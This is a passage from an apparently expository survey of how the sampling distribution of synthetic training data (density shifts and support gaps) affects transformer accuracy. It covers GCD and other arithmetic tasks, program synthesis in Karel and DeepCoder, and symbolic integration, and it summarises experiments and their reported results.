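Charton then changed how the generator draws the two numbers, but kept the set of possible pairs the same. With uniform sampling, 90% of numbers have six digits. With *log-uniform* sampling, the generator draws the logarithm of the number uniformly, so one-digit numbers are as common as six-digit ones. In a run of 300 million pairs, the expected number of pairs with both numbers below 10 is 0.02 with uniform sampling and about 8 million with log-uniform sampling.

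The test pairs were still uniform, and the networks did much better on them. The number of correct GCDs rose from 13 to 48 in base 10 and from 2 to 44 in base 31, and the best result in any base was 73. So the inputs that the first networks got wrong were not too hard for a transformer of this size.

The networks improved without seeing more of the inputs they had been failing on. According to Charton, log-uniform sampling leaves the frequencies of the GCDs unchanged. It also makes training less like the test, since pairs of six-digit numbers make up 81% of the test but under 3% of log-uniform training data. Charton attributes the improvement to the networks memorizing small cases and building on them, much as children first learn multiplication tables. If so, the important gap in the uniform training data was in small numbers, which rarely appear in the test.

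Log-uniform training also has an advantage in density ratios, meaning how often users send a pair divided by how often training samples it. If users send uniform pairs to a network trained on log-uniform ones, the ratio stays below about 190 for practically every pair. If users send log-uniform pairs to a network trained on uniform ones, the ratio reaches several hundred million, because uniform sampling almost never produces the smallest pairs.

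Charton also changed how often each GCD occurs by choosing the GCD first and then a pair that has it. With *log-uniform outcomes*, each GCD k from 1 to 100 has a probability proportional to 1/k. This raises the share of pairs with a GCD of 97 about thirtyfold, to 0.2%. It also excludes pairs with GCDs above 100, which make up 0.6% of uniformly sampled pairs, so the set of possible inputs shrinks slightly. With *uniform outcomes*, all GCDs from 1 to 100 are equally common.

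| Numbers in training | GCDs in training | Correct GCDs in base 10 | Best result in any base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | Natural frequencies | 13 | 38 |
| Uniform | Log-uniform | 14 | 62 |
| Log-uniform | Natural frequencies | 48 | 73 |
| Log-uniform | Log-uniform | 65 | 91 |
| Uniform | Uniform | 17 | 99 |

These results are mostly the best of several runs, and training lengths varied. Small differences therefore mean little, but the large ones are clear enough. The best networks trained on log-uniformly distributed numbers and outcomes correctly predicted every GCD up to 100 except the nine primes from 59 upwards.

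Full balance gave the highest count but made the network less reliable on common inputs. In base 10, the network still sorted pairs into groups by their last digits, but no answer within a group was more common than the others, so its choice kept changing. At one point in training, it answered 1 for the largest group and scored 81% on uniform pairs. After another 300,000 examples, it gave other answers for that group and its accuracy was 6%. A base-1000 network trained this way got 95 of the 100 GCDs right, but was correct on only 43% of pairs with a GCD of 1, by far the most common GCD among uniform pairs.

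Even when training outcomes were log-uniform, the base-2 network stopped correctly predicting a GCD of 1, and its accuracy on uniform pairs fell to 16.5%. Charton attributes this to a lack of examples, but that is hard to accept as a full explanation, since a GCD of 1 still accounted for about 19% of the training pairs.

### Other arithmetic tasks

*Learning Modular Exponentiation with Transformers* (Africa, Kapoor and Sorg, 2025) later reports the same effect in networks trained to raise one number to the power of another and give the remainder after division by a third. Accuracy on the same test set was 13% when the generator drew the base and exponent uniformly and 80% when it drew them log-uniformly. Keeping the numbers uniform but making all remainders equally common raised accuracy only to 28%.

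Africa and colleagues also examined a network partway through training on problems whose correct answer was 91. It answered 19 on common inputs and 1 on rare ones. They suggest that the network may default to 1 on rare or unseen inputs, which would resemble how the GCD networks default to a smaller divisor.

Modular addition is a more extreme case. In *Making Hard Problems Easier with Custom Data Distributions and Loss Regularization*, Saxena, Alfarano and colleagues (2024) trained networks to add 16 numbers and give the remainder after division by 257. They counted an answer as correct if it was within one of the true remainder. A network trained on uniformly drawn lists scored 1.2%, no better than guessing, even though its test data came from the same distribution. The same architecture scored 99.8% after the researchers added many lists of mostly zeros to the training data.

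A uniform generator produces a list with eight or more zeros less than once in a quadrillion draws, so the test contained none. Repeating some other fixed number worked about as well as repeating zero. As in Charton's experiment, the networks needed easy inputs that the ordinary generator almost never produces. A developer would at least notice this failure immediately, because the first network did no better on fresh samples from its own generator.

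Repetition can matter as much as the weights. In *Emergent properties with repeated examples*, Charton and Kempe (2024) trained networks to compute GCDs of uniformly sampled numbers, using about a billion examples. Networks trained on each pair only once learned 27 GCDs on average, while those trained on the same 25 million pairs 42 times each learned 62. The sampling distribution was the same, and the networks that learned more GCDs had trained on far fewer distinct pairs. An expected count is therefore an incomplete measure of what a network can learn from a run.

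Reweighting can also fail. *Transformers know more than they can tell* (Charton and Narayanan, 2025) studies a calculation from the Collatz problem, a puzzle about whole numbers. The calculation starts with an odd number n and replaces it with (3n + 1)/2 until the result is even, then halves until the result is odd. From 7 it goes up to 11, 17 and 26, then down to 13. Half of all odd numbers take one step up, a quarter take two, and so on, so numbers with many upward steps are rare. The networks learned the short calculations first and failed on the longest ones.

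Charton and Narayanan then made every number of upward steps from 1 to 16 equally common in training. Scores for networks that read numbers in an odd base fell from between 25% and 89% to close to zero, and most even-base networks also got worse. The new weights made long calculations more common but cut the simplest ones from half of the training data to a sixteenth. The researchers suggest that odd-base networks need the original imbalance to learn the task at all.

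Difficulty alone does not explain the original network's failures on long calculations. In base 24, it never solved a number with eleven or more upward steps. Such numbers make up about 0.1% of the test, which kept the natural frequencies, so solving them could hardly affect the score. After reweighting, accuracy in that base rose from 99.7% to 100% after rounding, which the network could not have reached without solving at least some of them.

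### Short programs

In arithmetic on pairs of numbers, we can fairly easily see which inputs are simple and which are rare. Voigt and colleagues applied a density shift to a task where this is less obvious. A network receives 1,000 points (x, y) and has to write a program that computes y from x. The programs come from a small grammar with the input x, the four arithmetic operations, and sine, cosine, exponential, logarithm and square root. Each program uses at most six of these operations. Programs have to compute numbers such as 0 and 1, for example by writing 0 as x − x.

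The researchers listed every program the grammar allows, then removed duplicates and programs without enough valid outputs, which left about 7 million. They set a fifth aside for testing and drew a million for each training set. An answer counts as correct if its outputs match the original program's at all 1,000 points, even if the two programs look different.

To control which programs are common, Voigt and colleagues placed each program in two 32-dimensional spaces, one where programs with similarly shaped graphs are close together and one where programs with similarly structured code are. Most programs cluster in the middle of each space, so a plain random sample would contain few unusual ones.

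*Inverse-density sampling* corrects for this by making the probability of drawing a program for the training set proportional to the program's average distance from its five nearest neighbours. This evens out the sampling but does not make it uniform, because crowded areas contain so many programs that they still supply more of the total.

The researchers compared three training distributions:

- The *semantic* distribution uses inverse-density sampling in the space of graph shapes, which favours programs with unusual behaviour.
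- The *syntactic* distribution uses it in the space of code structures, which favours programs with unusual structure.
- The *diverse* distribution does not use inverse-density sampling. It groups programs that compute the same function and samples evenly over the groups, so a function that the grammar can express in many ways does not dominate.

They then tested each network on new programs from all three distributions. The table gives the share of problems solved at the first attempt, averaged over five runs.

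| Training distribution | Diverse test | Semantic test | Syntactic test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diverse | 19.3% | 18.9% | 19.5% |
| Semantic | 9.9% | 30.5% | 10.6% |
| Syntactic | 15.5% | 13.2% | 18.4% |

A developer who trained on the semantic distribution and tested on fresh samples from it would report 30.5%. That network would score about 10% on problems users sent from either of the other two distributions, although the same grammar allows all of these programs. The network trained on the diverse distribution scored near 19% on all three tests, and did slightly better on the syntactic test than the network trained for it.

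The drop from 30.5% to about 10% may partly reflect a difference in difficulty between the test sets. Comparing networks within one column avoids this problem, because they are all tested on the same problems. On the diverse test, the semantic network solved 9.9% and the diverse network 19.3%. Both had the same architecture and number of training examples, so the semantic network missed at least 9 in every 100 of these problems because of its training distribution, even though the architecture could solve them. The experiment provides little information about the roughly 80% that neither network solved at the first attempt.

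Some of the success may come from near-duplicates. Many of the 7 million programs compute the same function in different ways, so a test problem could have an equivalent in training. When Voigt and colleagues repeated the experiment with only the shortest program for each function, the best score fell from 30.5% to 2.4%. They take the drop as a sign that the equivalent programs had helped a great deal, but the new training sets were also ten times smaller, and the experiment does not separate the two causes. The semantic network still did far better on its own distribution than on the others, where it scored 0.4%.

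### New behaviour and new structure

The researchers also tested networks on programs from outside the region that the training data covered. In each space they drew a sphere around the centre, large enough to contain 80% of the programs. They trained networks on programs inside the sphere and tested them on new programs from inside and outside it.

The networks solved 13.1% of problems whether or not the behaviour was unusual. When the code structure was unusual, the share solved fell from 18.8% to 13.0%, a relative loss of about 30%. Voigt and colleagues conclude that a network can combine familiar pieces of code to match an unfamiliar graph, but has trouble when the code itself needs an unfamiliar structure.

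This loss is smaller than some of the density-shift losses. On the diverse and syntactic tests, the semantic network solved a little over half as many problems as the diverse one. A membership check based on the exact boundary of the sphere would have rejected the structurally new programs and accepted every program in the density-shift tests, where the larger losses occurred. The comparison is rough because no network was trained on programs outside the sphere, so part of the 30% loss could reflect harder problems.

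A membership check would suit this task poorly anyway. The input is a set of points, so the check would have to determine whether any allowed program fits them, and finding one would solve the problem. The user can also run the network's program on the 1,000 points to see whether it is right. Checking the program's grammar is much less useful. In a typical test of 1,000 problems, the networks wrote only 20 to 26 ungrammatical programs, and many of the incorrect programs came close to the target values.

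### Distance to the nearest training program

To find out which problems the networks solved, Voigt and colleagues measured how far each test program was from its nearest neighbour in the training set. When they tested networks on distributions other than their own, the solved programs were on average closer to a training program than the failed ones. On the diverse test, almost every program had a close neighbour, and distance made practically no difference. They argue that the networks mostly interpolate between known programs rather than work out solutions from basic rules.

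The distances alone do not prove this, because a program far from all others may be hard for reasons unrelated to training. Length is not an obvious reason, since the networks solved roughly the same share of programs at each length in the main experiment. The researchers did not run the direct test, which would have been to add neighbours around the isolated programs and train again.

More computing power helped, with diminishing returns. Voigt and colleagues trained networks with two to eight layers and found that scores rose log-linearly with compute, so multiplying the compute by a fixed factor added about the same number of percentage points each time. The gap between familiar and unfamiliar code structure widened as the networks grew. A large gap remained even when a network had ten attempts per problem, which raised its scores to 41.6% inside the sphere and 30.5% outside.

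All of these networks were small enough to train on one graphics card in a day or less, and even the best failed on most problems at the first attempt. They also had to write the program without working through intermediate steps first. The log-linear trend therefore describes small networks on short formulas and may not hold for large models that reason at length before they answer.

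## Robot programs in the Karel language

Voigt and colleagues listed every program that their grammar allows, so they knew exactly what their generator could produce. Developers who train on someone else's dataset rarely know this much. One such dataset contains more than a million random programs in Karel, a teaching language for steering a robot around a grid. *The Shape of a Program* (2026) still uses Karel as a test domain, but the most relevant experiments date from 2018 to 2021 and used small networks. Their accuracies are out of date, but the experiments are still instructive because researchers later worked out what the generator had left out.

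The robot can move one cell forward, turn left, turn right, pick up a marker or put one down. A cell is empty, contains a wall or holds one to nine markers. Programs have no variables and combine the five actions with conditions, loops that repeat a fixed number of times, and "while" loops that run as long as a condition holds.

The network receives five pairs of grids, each showing the world before and after a hidden program ran, and has to infer a program from them. The inferred program counts as correct if it reproduces all five pairs and a sixth that the network did not see, even if it differs from the hidden program.

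Bunel, Hausknecht and colleagues (2018) were the first to train a network on this dataset, in *Leveraging Grammar and Reinforcement Learning for Neural Program Synthesis*. Their generator draws a random program from the grammar, runs it on random grids and keeps six of the resulting input-output pairs, chosen so that together they cover every branch of the program. It discards programs that have no visible effect or contain pointless steps, such as a left turn immediately after a right turn.

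Bunel and colleagues never say which distributions the programs and grids come from, as Clymo, Manukian and colleagues (2019) point out in *Data Generation for Neural Programming by Example*. The best clue is *Neural Program Meta-Induction* (Devlin, Bunel and colleagues, 2017), an earlier paper by much the same team. Microsoft Research's *Dataset for Learning Karel Programs*, the page that hosts the data, also cites it. In the 2017 paper, the generator chooses among the grammar's options with equal probability, nests loops and conditions at most four deep, and stops at 20 statements. It throws out a grid if the robot hits an obstacle or does not move. The later dataset has smaller grids (up to 16 cells a side instead of 20), so other rules may have changed too.

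A membership check for this task could test whether the program follows the grammar and whether the grids stay within the written limits on size, walls and markers. Every synthetic test set described below would pass. A deployed system could check only the grids, because the program is what the user wants to find.

### The same programs on different grids

Shin, Kant and colleagues (2019), in *Synthetic Datasets for Neural Program Synthesis*, retrained the network of Bunel and colleagues and got 73.52% accuracy on the standard test set. Accuracy fell to 27.9% when they kept the test programs but replaced the grids. They drew the new grids' height and width, the share of cells with walls, the share with markers and the number of markers per filled cell, each from a uniform distribution. They discarded grids on which the program crashed and sets of grids that left a branch unvisited.

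To find out which grids caused the trouble, Shin and colleagues built twelve narrower test sets. In the worst one, 5% of the cells had walls and 85% had markers, and half of the cells with markers held nine, the maximum. The network solved 0.04% of these problems. It solved 24.30% in a set that had the same shares of walls and markers but where most cells with markers held only one or two.

It's unclear whether the sampler could have produced such grids. If it put markers in each cell independently with probability 10%, a grid of 100 cells would have markers in 85 or more of them about five times in 10^69 draws, but would still be inside the support. If the sampler placed at most 20 markers per grid, the same grid would be outside the support. The published descriptions fit both possibilities. The same uncertainty applies to many of the evenly sampled grids.

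The 0.04% is in doubt. Suh and Timen (2020), in *Creating Synthetic Datasets via Evolution for Neural Program Synthesis*, rebuilt the twelve test sets from the published description. With the original training data, they measured 18.77% on the worst set and an average of 29.61% across the twelve, compared with Shin and colleagues' average of 10.68%. Several variations of the procedure also gave about 30%. Their best guess is that Shin and colleagues' network settled into a poor solution during training.

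If that guess is right, two networks trained on the same data can perform equally well on fresh samples while one solves almost a fifth of the problems in some region and the other solves practically none. These two scored 73.52% and 73.44% on the standard test. Either way, accuracy in this region is far below accuracy on the standard test.

### Nested loops

Shin and colleagues also changed the programs while trying to keep the grids similar to those in training. The network solved 0.64% of the problems when every program had a "while" loop inside another, and 2.23% when every program had a "while" loop inside a condition.

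Shin and colleagues describe such programs as relatively rare in the training data, so the sampler could produce them, and the 2017 rules allow up to four levels of nesting. Both test sets therefore lie inside the sampler's support. Rarity may not be the only cause of the failures, because nested loops are also harder to infer from five pairs of grids. Shin and colleagues don't report retraining the model with more nested loops.

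Counting nested loops in the training programs probably overstates how much the network could learn about them. Chen, Song and Tian (2021), in *Latent Execution for Neural Program Synthesis*, found that a network could solve nearly half of the Karel samples with programs that had no loops or conditions. Many loops in the random programs are therefore not needed to match the grids that accompany them. A training sample whose program contains a nested loop may provide no evidence of what the loop does.

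For comparison, Shin, Kant and colleagues (2018) tested networks on programs that were certainly outside the training support, in an earlier workshop paper with the same title as the 2019 one. They split the data by whether a program has an odd or even number of tokens (its words and symbols) and trained a network on each half. The network trained on odd lengths solved 59.26% of odd-length problems and 41.69% of even-length ones. The network trained on even lengths solved 62.58% of even-length problems and 40.74% of odd-length ones.

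These losses are much smaller than those on nested loops, even though the intended programs could never have occurred in training. The networks reproduced the intended program exactly in only 0.84% of problems from the unfamiliar half, so nearly all of their correct answers were different programs with the same effect. The training generator may therefore have allowed these grids even though it could not produce the intended programs.

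### Short programs that the sampler could not produce

Programs that consist only of actions should be the easiest to infer, and the network solved 99.24% of those in the standard test set. Shin and colleagues then made their own test sets by listing action-only programs of one to eight actions. Karel has five actions, so there are 5^L programs of length L. They used up to 500 programs per length, each with ten different sets of grids whose inputs came from the training data. The network solved 8 of the 50 one-action problems (16%). Its accuracy rose with length and reached 73.06% for eight actions.

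Shin and colleagues looked for the difference and found that every program in the existing training and test sets has at least two actions and at least one "move". They concluded that pruning had removed the programs that didn't meet these conditions. The rule that Devlin and colleagues describe would explain why every program has a "move", because a program without one never moves the robot, and the generator would throw out every grid for it.

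The grammar allows a program that consists of a single left turn, and a parser accepts it, but the sampler and its filters could never produce it. They also could never produce the other four one-action programs, or at least 16 of the 25 two-action programs, because those 16 contain no "move". At least 17% of the eight-action programs are excluded because they lack a "move", and others are excluded because they contain pointless turns.

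Even the short programs that the generator could produce must have been scarce. Devlin and colleagues included each program only once. If the later dataset follows this rule, at most nine of its million programs consist of just two actions.

The table compares the network's accuracy with the share of programs that contain a "move", which is 1 − 0.8^L for programs of L actions. The last column gives the accuracy after Shin and colleagues added action-only programs to the training data.

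| Actions | Programs with a "move" | Accuracy, original training | Accuracy, action-only programs added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 16.00% | 20.00% |
| 2 | 36% | 30.00% | 41.60% |
| 3 | 49% | 44.24% | 52.24% |
| 4 | 59% | 52.88% | 61.72% |
| 5 | 67% | 56.56% | 63.04% |
| 6 | 74% | 66.94% | 72.20% |
| 7 | 79% | 67.16% | 72.74% |
| 8 | 83% | 73.06% | 78.12% |

The accuracies stay close to the share of programs with a "move". We would expect this if the network solved most problems whose program contains a "move" and few of the others, which would also explain why longer programs seemed easier. Shin and colleagues do not report results for the two groups separately, so the match is only suggestive evidence for this explanation.

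Missing data alone doesn't easily explain the last column. Shin and colleagues added 20,000 random action-only programs of each length from 1 to 20. About 79,000 of these 400,000 programs should contain no "move", and 20,000 have just one action, so the retrained network had plenty of examples of what the pruning had removed. It still solved only 10 of the 50 one-action problems, the same as the number whose answer is a single "move". Shin and colleagues allow for undiscovered differences between their programs and those in the dataset, and some of these differences probably remained after retraining. The pruning may therefore account for only part of the 16%.

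### Rebalancing a generator

Shin and colleagues propose an algorithm for evening out a generator's output without rewriting the generator. Inverse-density sampling, which Voigt and colleagues used, relies on distances between programs. This algorithm relies on a feature that the developer chooses:

1. Choose a feature with a limited number of values, such as how deeply a program nests its loops and conditions.
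2. Draw a sample from the ordinary generator, determine its value and add one to the count for that value.
3. Divide the count of the rarest value by the count of this sample's value, and keep the sample with that probability.
4. Repeat until the dataset is large enough.

Suppose 90% of programs have no nesting, 9% have one level and 1% have two. In 10,000 draws, the generator produces about 9,000, 900 and 100 programs respectively. Once the counts have settled, the algorithm keeps one in 90 of the first kind, one in nine of the second and all of the third. That leaves about 100 of each, so the feature is evenly distributed, but the algorithm has discarded 97% of the samples.

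A tolerance ε reduces the waste. If p is the share of draws with the sample's value and p_min the share with the rarest value, the probability of keeping the sample becomes

(p_min + ε) / (p + ε).

With ε = 0.025, the probabilities in the example are 3.8%, 30% and 100%. The algorithm keeps about 714 of the 10,000 programs instead of 300, but only 14% of them have two levels of nesting. Shin and colleagues prove that it needs an average of at most 1 + 1/ε draws per sample kept, or 41 here.

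The algorithm can only change the weights of samples that the generator already produces. It could not have restored the one-action programs, so Shin and colleagues had to write a separate generator for them. Very rare values cause a similar problem. If ε is zero, the algorithm keeps no samples until every value has appeared at least once. When Suh and Timen applied it to a list-processing language, they grouped numbers into bins of ten so that every value would appear within a reasonable time.

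Shin and colleagues also tried the algorithm on a simpler task, in which a network reads an arithmetic expression such as 5+4*(2+3) and gives the last digit of the result. They took two ordinary generators and evened out the distribution of one of five features at a time, such as the length or the number of parentheses. Every feature gave a modest gain in accuracy on a mixture of four test distributions. The gains were 1.2 to 4.4 percentage points for one generator, from a baseline of 83.83%, and 3.8 to 6.7 points for the other, from 78.25%.

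### Results of retraining on balanced grids

Shin and colleagues drew the sizes, proportions of walls and numbers of markers for new Karel grids directly from uniform distributions, as they had for the test that gave 27.9%. They therefore did not need to count and reject grids by feature. They replaced the grids in the training data with the new ones, left the programs unchanged and trained the same architecture again. Suh and Timen later repeated the experiment.

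| Test set | Shin and colleagues, original grids | Shin and colleagues, balanced grids | Suh and Timen, original grids | Suh and Timen, balanced grids |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 73.52% | slightly lower | 73.44% | 60.68% |
| 85% of cells with markers, mostly one or two | 24.30% | 69.37% | 42.52% | 58.92% |
| 85% of cells with markers, mostly eight or nine | 0.04% | 68.99% | 18.77% | 57.83% |
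| Average of the twelve narrow sets | 10.68% | 69.65% | 29.61% | 62.46% |

On the worst set, retraining raised accuracy from 0.04% to 68.99%, so the problems were not too hard for the network. The programs were the same in both training runs, so the grids probably caused the earlier failure. Retraining corrected a density shift if the original sampler gave crowded grids a small probability, or widened the support of the training distribution if the sampler could not produce them at all.

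Shin and colleagues describe the loss on the standard test as minor, while Suh and Timen measured a drop of almost 13 points. For comparison, adding the action-only programs had lowered the standard score only from 73.52% to 71.8%. A developer whose users mostly send grids like those in the original dataset might reasonably decline to give up 13 points.

Shin and colleagues trained networks on narrow distributions of grids. Each network scored 60% to 70% on the distribution it was trained on and usually did far worse on the others. The network trained on balanced grids got similar scores on all of them.

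On 36 problems that people had written for beginners' courses, the original network solved four and the one trained on balanced grids solved seven. Many of these problems need long programs, and all come with fewer than five pairs of grids, often only one, whereas training had always supplied five. A specification with a single pair was therefore outside the support, and a check that counted the pairs would have caught it.

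Shin and colleagues then closed this gap in the support by varying the number of pairs from one to five during training. This helped both networks. The one with the original grids now solved 12 problems and the one with balanced grids 11, so balancing the grids no longer made a visible difference. Shin and colleagues found that the grids in the exercises resemble those in the original dataset, so balancing had little to improve. With 36 problems, a difference of one or even three could also be chance.

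### Searching for the hard regions

The developer has to know which features to balance. Shin and colleagues call this one of the core limitations of their method, since someone has to think of marker counts before anyone can even them out. Suh and Timen press the objection and propose to let an evolutionary search find the difficult inputs instead:

1. Describe a family of distributions with a few adjustable numbers. For Karel, these are the height and width of the grid and the shares of cells with walls and markers.
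2. Pick some members of the family at random, draw 100 problems from each and measure how often the current network fails.
3. Keep the distributions with the most failures, add slightly altered copies of them and test again. For Karel, two rounds of alterations were enough.
4. Add problems from the hardest distribution to the training data, retrain the network and start a new search.

On Karel, this worked about as well as balancing the grids. The average over the twelve narrow sets was 62.53%, compared with 62.46% for balancing, and the standard score was 62.60%, compared with 60.68%.

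The search had a clearer advantage in DeepCoder, a small language for manipulating lists of whole numbers. Many DeepCoder programs accept only certain inputs, which makes it hard to even out the inputs across all programs. Rebalancing brought the chosen features only 10.7% closer to a uniform distribution, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, compared with more than 90% for the shares of walls and markers in Karel. Suh and Timen tested the trained networks on five-line programs with inputs from a different sampling method, which favours small numbers. The network trained on rebalanced data solved 21.8%, and the one trained with the search solved 89.0%.

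Suh and Timen also used the search to build test sets, by looking for the distribution on which each trained network did worst. The network trained on rebalanced DeepCoder data scored at least 20% on all of their ready-made tests of five-line programs, but only 9% on a distribution the search found.

The search still needs human judgement, because someone has to choose the family of distributions. Suh and Timen argue that this is easier than choosing features, since a developer can take the largest family that the computer can search. But the search can miss hard distributions. Their best network scored 81% on the hardest distribution the search found, and only 70% on a hand-designed test with inputs limited to numbers from 1 to 10. Failing to find hard regions is therefore weak evidence that there are none.

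### Later work on synthetic programs

Clymo and colleagues used a constraint solver, a program that finds values satisfying a list of conditions, to generate more varied examples for DeepCoder programs. They trained four networks, each on data from a different generation method. The networks did almost equally well on fresh data from their own generators, but differed considerably on data from the others. All test sets used the same held-out programs, so the differences came from the example inputs. A developer who saw only the scores on fresh data from each network's own generator would have had no reason to prefer one generator, although the most varied examples produced the most robust network.

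Chen and colleagues raised accuracy on the standard Karel test from 86.04% to 89.36% by replacing the training programs with simpler ones that a trained network had written for the same grids, then training again. The new programs were more concentrated on short, simple code, so nested loops probably became even rarer in training. The test problems came from the original sampler, which rarely produces nested loops or crowded grids, so the higher score is no evidence of progress on them.

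Pretrained language models still have this problem. *Is Programming by Example solved by LLMs?* (2024) fine-tuned a model on short programs in LOGO, a drawing language, and tested it on drawings that need more than twelve lines of code. The model solved only a handful, and only after a long search through candidate programs. When the researchers retrained it on its own successes, it learned to solve similar drawings reliably but never solved the dissimilar ones. A model fine-tuned on the longer programs could solve those too.

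## Symbolic integration

Symbolic integration is the task of finding a function F whose derivative is a given function f. For example, the integral of 2x is x² (plus any constant). Finding F can be hard even for experts, but checking it is routine. A computer can usually check an answer completely by differentiating F and comparing the result with f. This check is stronger than the one for Karel programs, which can reproduce all five pairs of grids and still be wrong on the sixth.

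Lample and Charton (2019), in *Deep Learning for Symbolic Mathematics*, treated integration as a translation task and trained a six-layer transformer to output F given f. The network is small and old, but other researchers have examined it closely. It scored almost 100% on new problems from its generators and failed on problems that look much easier.

### Three ways to generate problems

A random function in this work is a tree of up to 15 operators, a term that here includes functions such as sine and square root. Each leaf of the tree is either x or a whole number from −5 to 5, excluding zero. Training needs pairs of a function and its integral, and Lample and Charton produced them in three ways:

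- *Forward generation* draws a random f and has SymPy, a free computer algebra program, integrate it. If SymPy fails, the generator discards f.
- *Backward generation* draws a random F and differentiates it. This always works and is fast.
- *Generation by parts* draws two random functions F and G with derivatives f and g, and uses the rule ∫Fg = FG − ∫fG. If the dataset already contains the integral of fG, the rule gives the integral of Fg without any help from SymPy.

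The three methods produce problems and answers of different lengths. Forward generation tends to produce short problems with long answers, averaging 19 and 50 symbols respectively. Backward generation does the opposite, with averages of 70 and 21. Problems generated using integration by parts average 18 symbols, and their answers average 26.

The function x³ sin(x) shows what backward generation misses. Its integral is

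−x³ cos(x) + 3x² sin(x) + 6x cos(x) − 6 sin(x).

To produce this problem, the backward generator would have to draw all four terms of the answer, with exactly these coefficients, by chance. Lample and Charton count 15 operators in the answer, which is just within the limit, and call the probability of generating it very low. Forward generation only has to draw x³ sin(x).

An exact membership check would be useless for these generators. The forward generator keeps a function only if SymPy can integrate it, so the check would have to run SymPy, which would also give the answer. For the backward generator, the check would have to determine whether the input is the derivative of some function with at most 15 operators, which is the original integration problem. The practical alternative is a parser that accepts any expression built from the permitted operators.

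### Training on one generator, testing on another

Lample and Charton trained networks on different combinations of the three datasets and tested each network on new problems from all three. Each network generated 50 candidate answers per problem using *beam search*, which keeps the most probable partial answers at each step. The table gives the share of problems for which at least one candidate was correct.

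| Training data | Forward test | Backward test | By-parts test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | 96.2% | 17.2% | 88.9% |
| Backward | 27.5% | 99.7% | 59.2% |
| Backward and by parts | 56.1% | 99.7% | 99.5% |
| All three | 94.3% | 99.7% | 99.7% |

With only one candidate answer per problem, the forward network solved 10.9% of the backward test and the backward network solved 18.9% of the forward test. Lample and Charton attribute the low scores to differences in expression length. A network trained on backward data learns that integration makes expressions shorter, which is wrong for most forward problems. The backward network could not integrate functions as simple as x⁵ sin(x).

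The last row shows that the problems were not too hard for the architecture. It does not show that a density shift caused all the failures, because the supports differ too. SymPy solves only about 30% of the backward test problems, so the forward generator could not have produced the other 70%. The forward network did succeed on some problems outside its generator's support, correctly integrating functions that SymPy could not, such as x²(tan²(x) + 1) + 2x tan(x) + 1, whose integral is x² tan(x) + x.

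The choice of test set also affects the work's best-known result. On 500 backward problems, a network trained on problems from the same generator and allowed ten candidate answers per problem solved 99.6%, while Mathematica solved 84.0%, Maple 67.4% and Matlab 65.2%. The forward network, which solved 17.2% of the full backward test, would have come last by a wide margin.

Many test problems were also close copies of training problems. In *A Survey on the Use of Machine Learning within Computer Algebra*, Shafiq, England and Zaidi (2026) report that up to 74% of the test expressions in one analysis differed from a training expression only in a constant or a sign. *Generating Elementary Integrable Expressions* (2023) adds that training on all three datasets may only teach a network the patterns of the three generators, which a user's problem need not share.

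### Familiar functions with unusual numbers

Welleck, West and colleagues (2021), in *Symbolic Brittleness in Sequence Models*, tested the released version of the network trained on all three datasets. With ten candidate answers per problem, it scored between 95.6% and 99.6% on its own three test sets. The team gave it simple functions, such as a cosine with two coefficients, and differentiated its answers to check them.

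The generator draws only numbers up to 5, but larger ones arise when it simplifies or differentiates an expression. In a sample of 200,000 training sequences, 99.4% of the positive integers were between 1 and 100, 0.2% were between 100 and 200, and only 0.096% were between 1,000 and 2,000. As Welleck and colleagues raised the coefficients, the model's failure rate on some simple functions approached 100%.

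The network also failed often when both coefficients were between 1 and 100. The table shows how often the network found no correct answer among its first one, ten or fifty candidates, based on 1,000 problems of each kind.

| Function | 1 candidate | 10 candidates | 50 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| k₁x | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| k₁ ln(k₂x) | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| k₁x⁴² | 45.5% | 6.1% | 0% |
| k₁ exp(k₂x) | 30.3% | 20.8% | 15.4% |
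| k₁ cos(k₂x) | 28.2% | 20.7% | 10.6% |
| k₁ tan(k₂x) | 24.2% | 17.4% | 13.9% |

To integrate the logarithm, the network only has to copy the two coefficients into a fixed pattern, and to integrate k₁x, it only has to divide by 2. To integrate the cosine, it has to divide one coefficient by the other. The integral of 17 cos(83x) is (17/83) sin(83x), but the network answered (1/17) sin(83x). Differentiating that answer gives (83/17) cos(83x), or about 4.9 cos(83x), instead of 17 cos(83x).

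This problem is inside the support. The forward generator can build 17 as 4·4 + 1 and 83 as 4·4·5 + 3, so it can draw

(4·4 + 1) · cos((4·4·5 + 3) · x),

which has eight operators and simplifies to 17 cos(83x). But even after it has drawn the right tree and the right operators, all eight leaves still have to take the right values. If the eleven possible leaf values are equally likely, this happens once in about 214 million attempts, and the forward dataset has 20 million examples. Other constructions give the same function, but its expected count is almost certainly far below 1. The range "1 to 100" therefore covers 99.4% of the integers and still contains many problems that training never included.

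The network integrated 30 cos(39x) correctly even though that input must also be extremely rare, so rarity alone does not distinguish the failures from the successes. The network had learned enough about cosines and division to get most new pairs of coefficients right, but a user cannot tell from the input which pairs it will get wrong.

Small changes to ordinary test problems also caused failures. Welleck and colleagues took validation problems that the network had solved and multiplied each function by a whole number between 1 and 100. The network's first answer was then wrong in 16.3% of cases. When they added eˣ to each function instead, the first answer was wrong in 3.3% of cases.

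They also automated the search for failures with a genetic algorithm:

1. Start with a few simple problems and alter them at random, for example by changing a number or adding a term.
2. Give the altered problems to the network and save those it gets wrong, with a preference for short ones.
3. Group the failures by similarity and start the next round from the best of each group, so that the search doesn't keep finding variants of one problem.

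This search alters single problems, whereas Suh and Timen's search for hard Karel problems altered whole distributions. With the standard settings, it collected 1,000 failures in three rounds, each taking about four minutes on one graphics card. Some of the failures were on very simple problems. The network integrated the constant −103 correctly, but for −104 it answered x² + 2x − (x + 25)², which simplifies to −48x − 625 instead of the correct −104x.

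### Sums of functions it can integrate

The integral of a sum is the sum of the integrals, so a person who can integrate two functions can also integrate their sum. Welleck and colleagues collected functions that the network integrated correctly, added together two, three or four of them chosen at random, and tested the network on the sums. The table shows how often its first answer was wrong.

| Functions in the sum | Coefficient problems | Exponent problems | Validation problems |
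|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 29.2% | 84.9% | 15.0% |
| 3 | 61.0% | 99.5% | 43.6% |
| 4 | 60.0% | 99.8% | 79.2% |

The coefficient problems come from the tests of simple functions above. The exponent problems are powers and roots of x, with numbers up to 1,000. For example, the network correctly integrated x²⁰⁹ to x²¹⁰/210 and x⁷⁶⁴ to x⁷⁶⁵/765. For their sum, it answered x²⁰⁵/205, whose derivative is x²⁰⁴, so it dropped one term and got the exponent of the other wrong.

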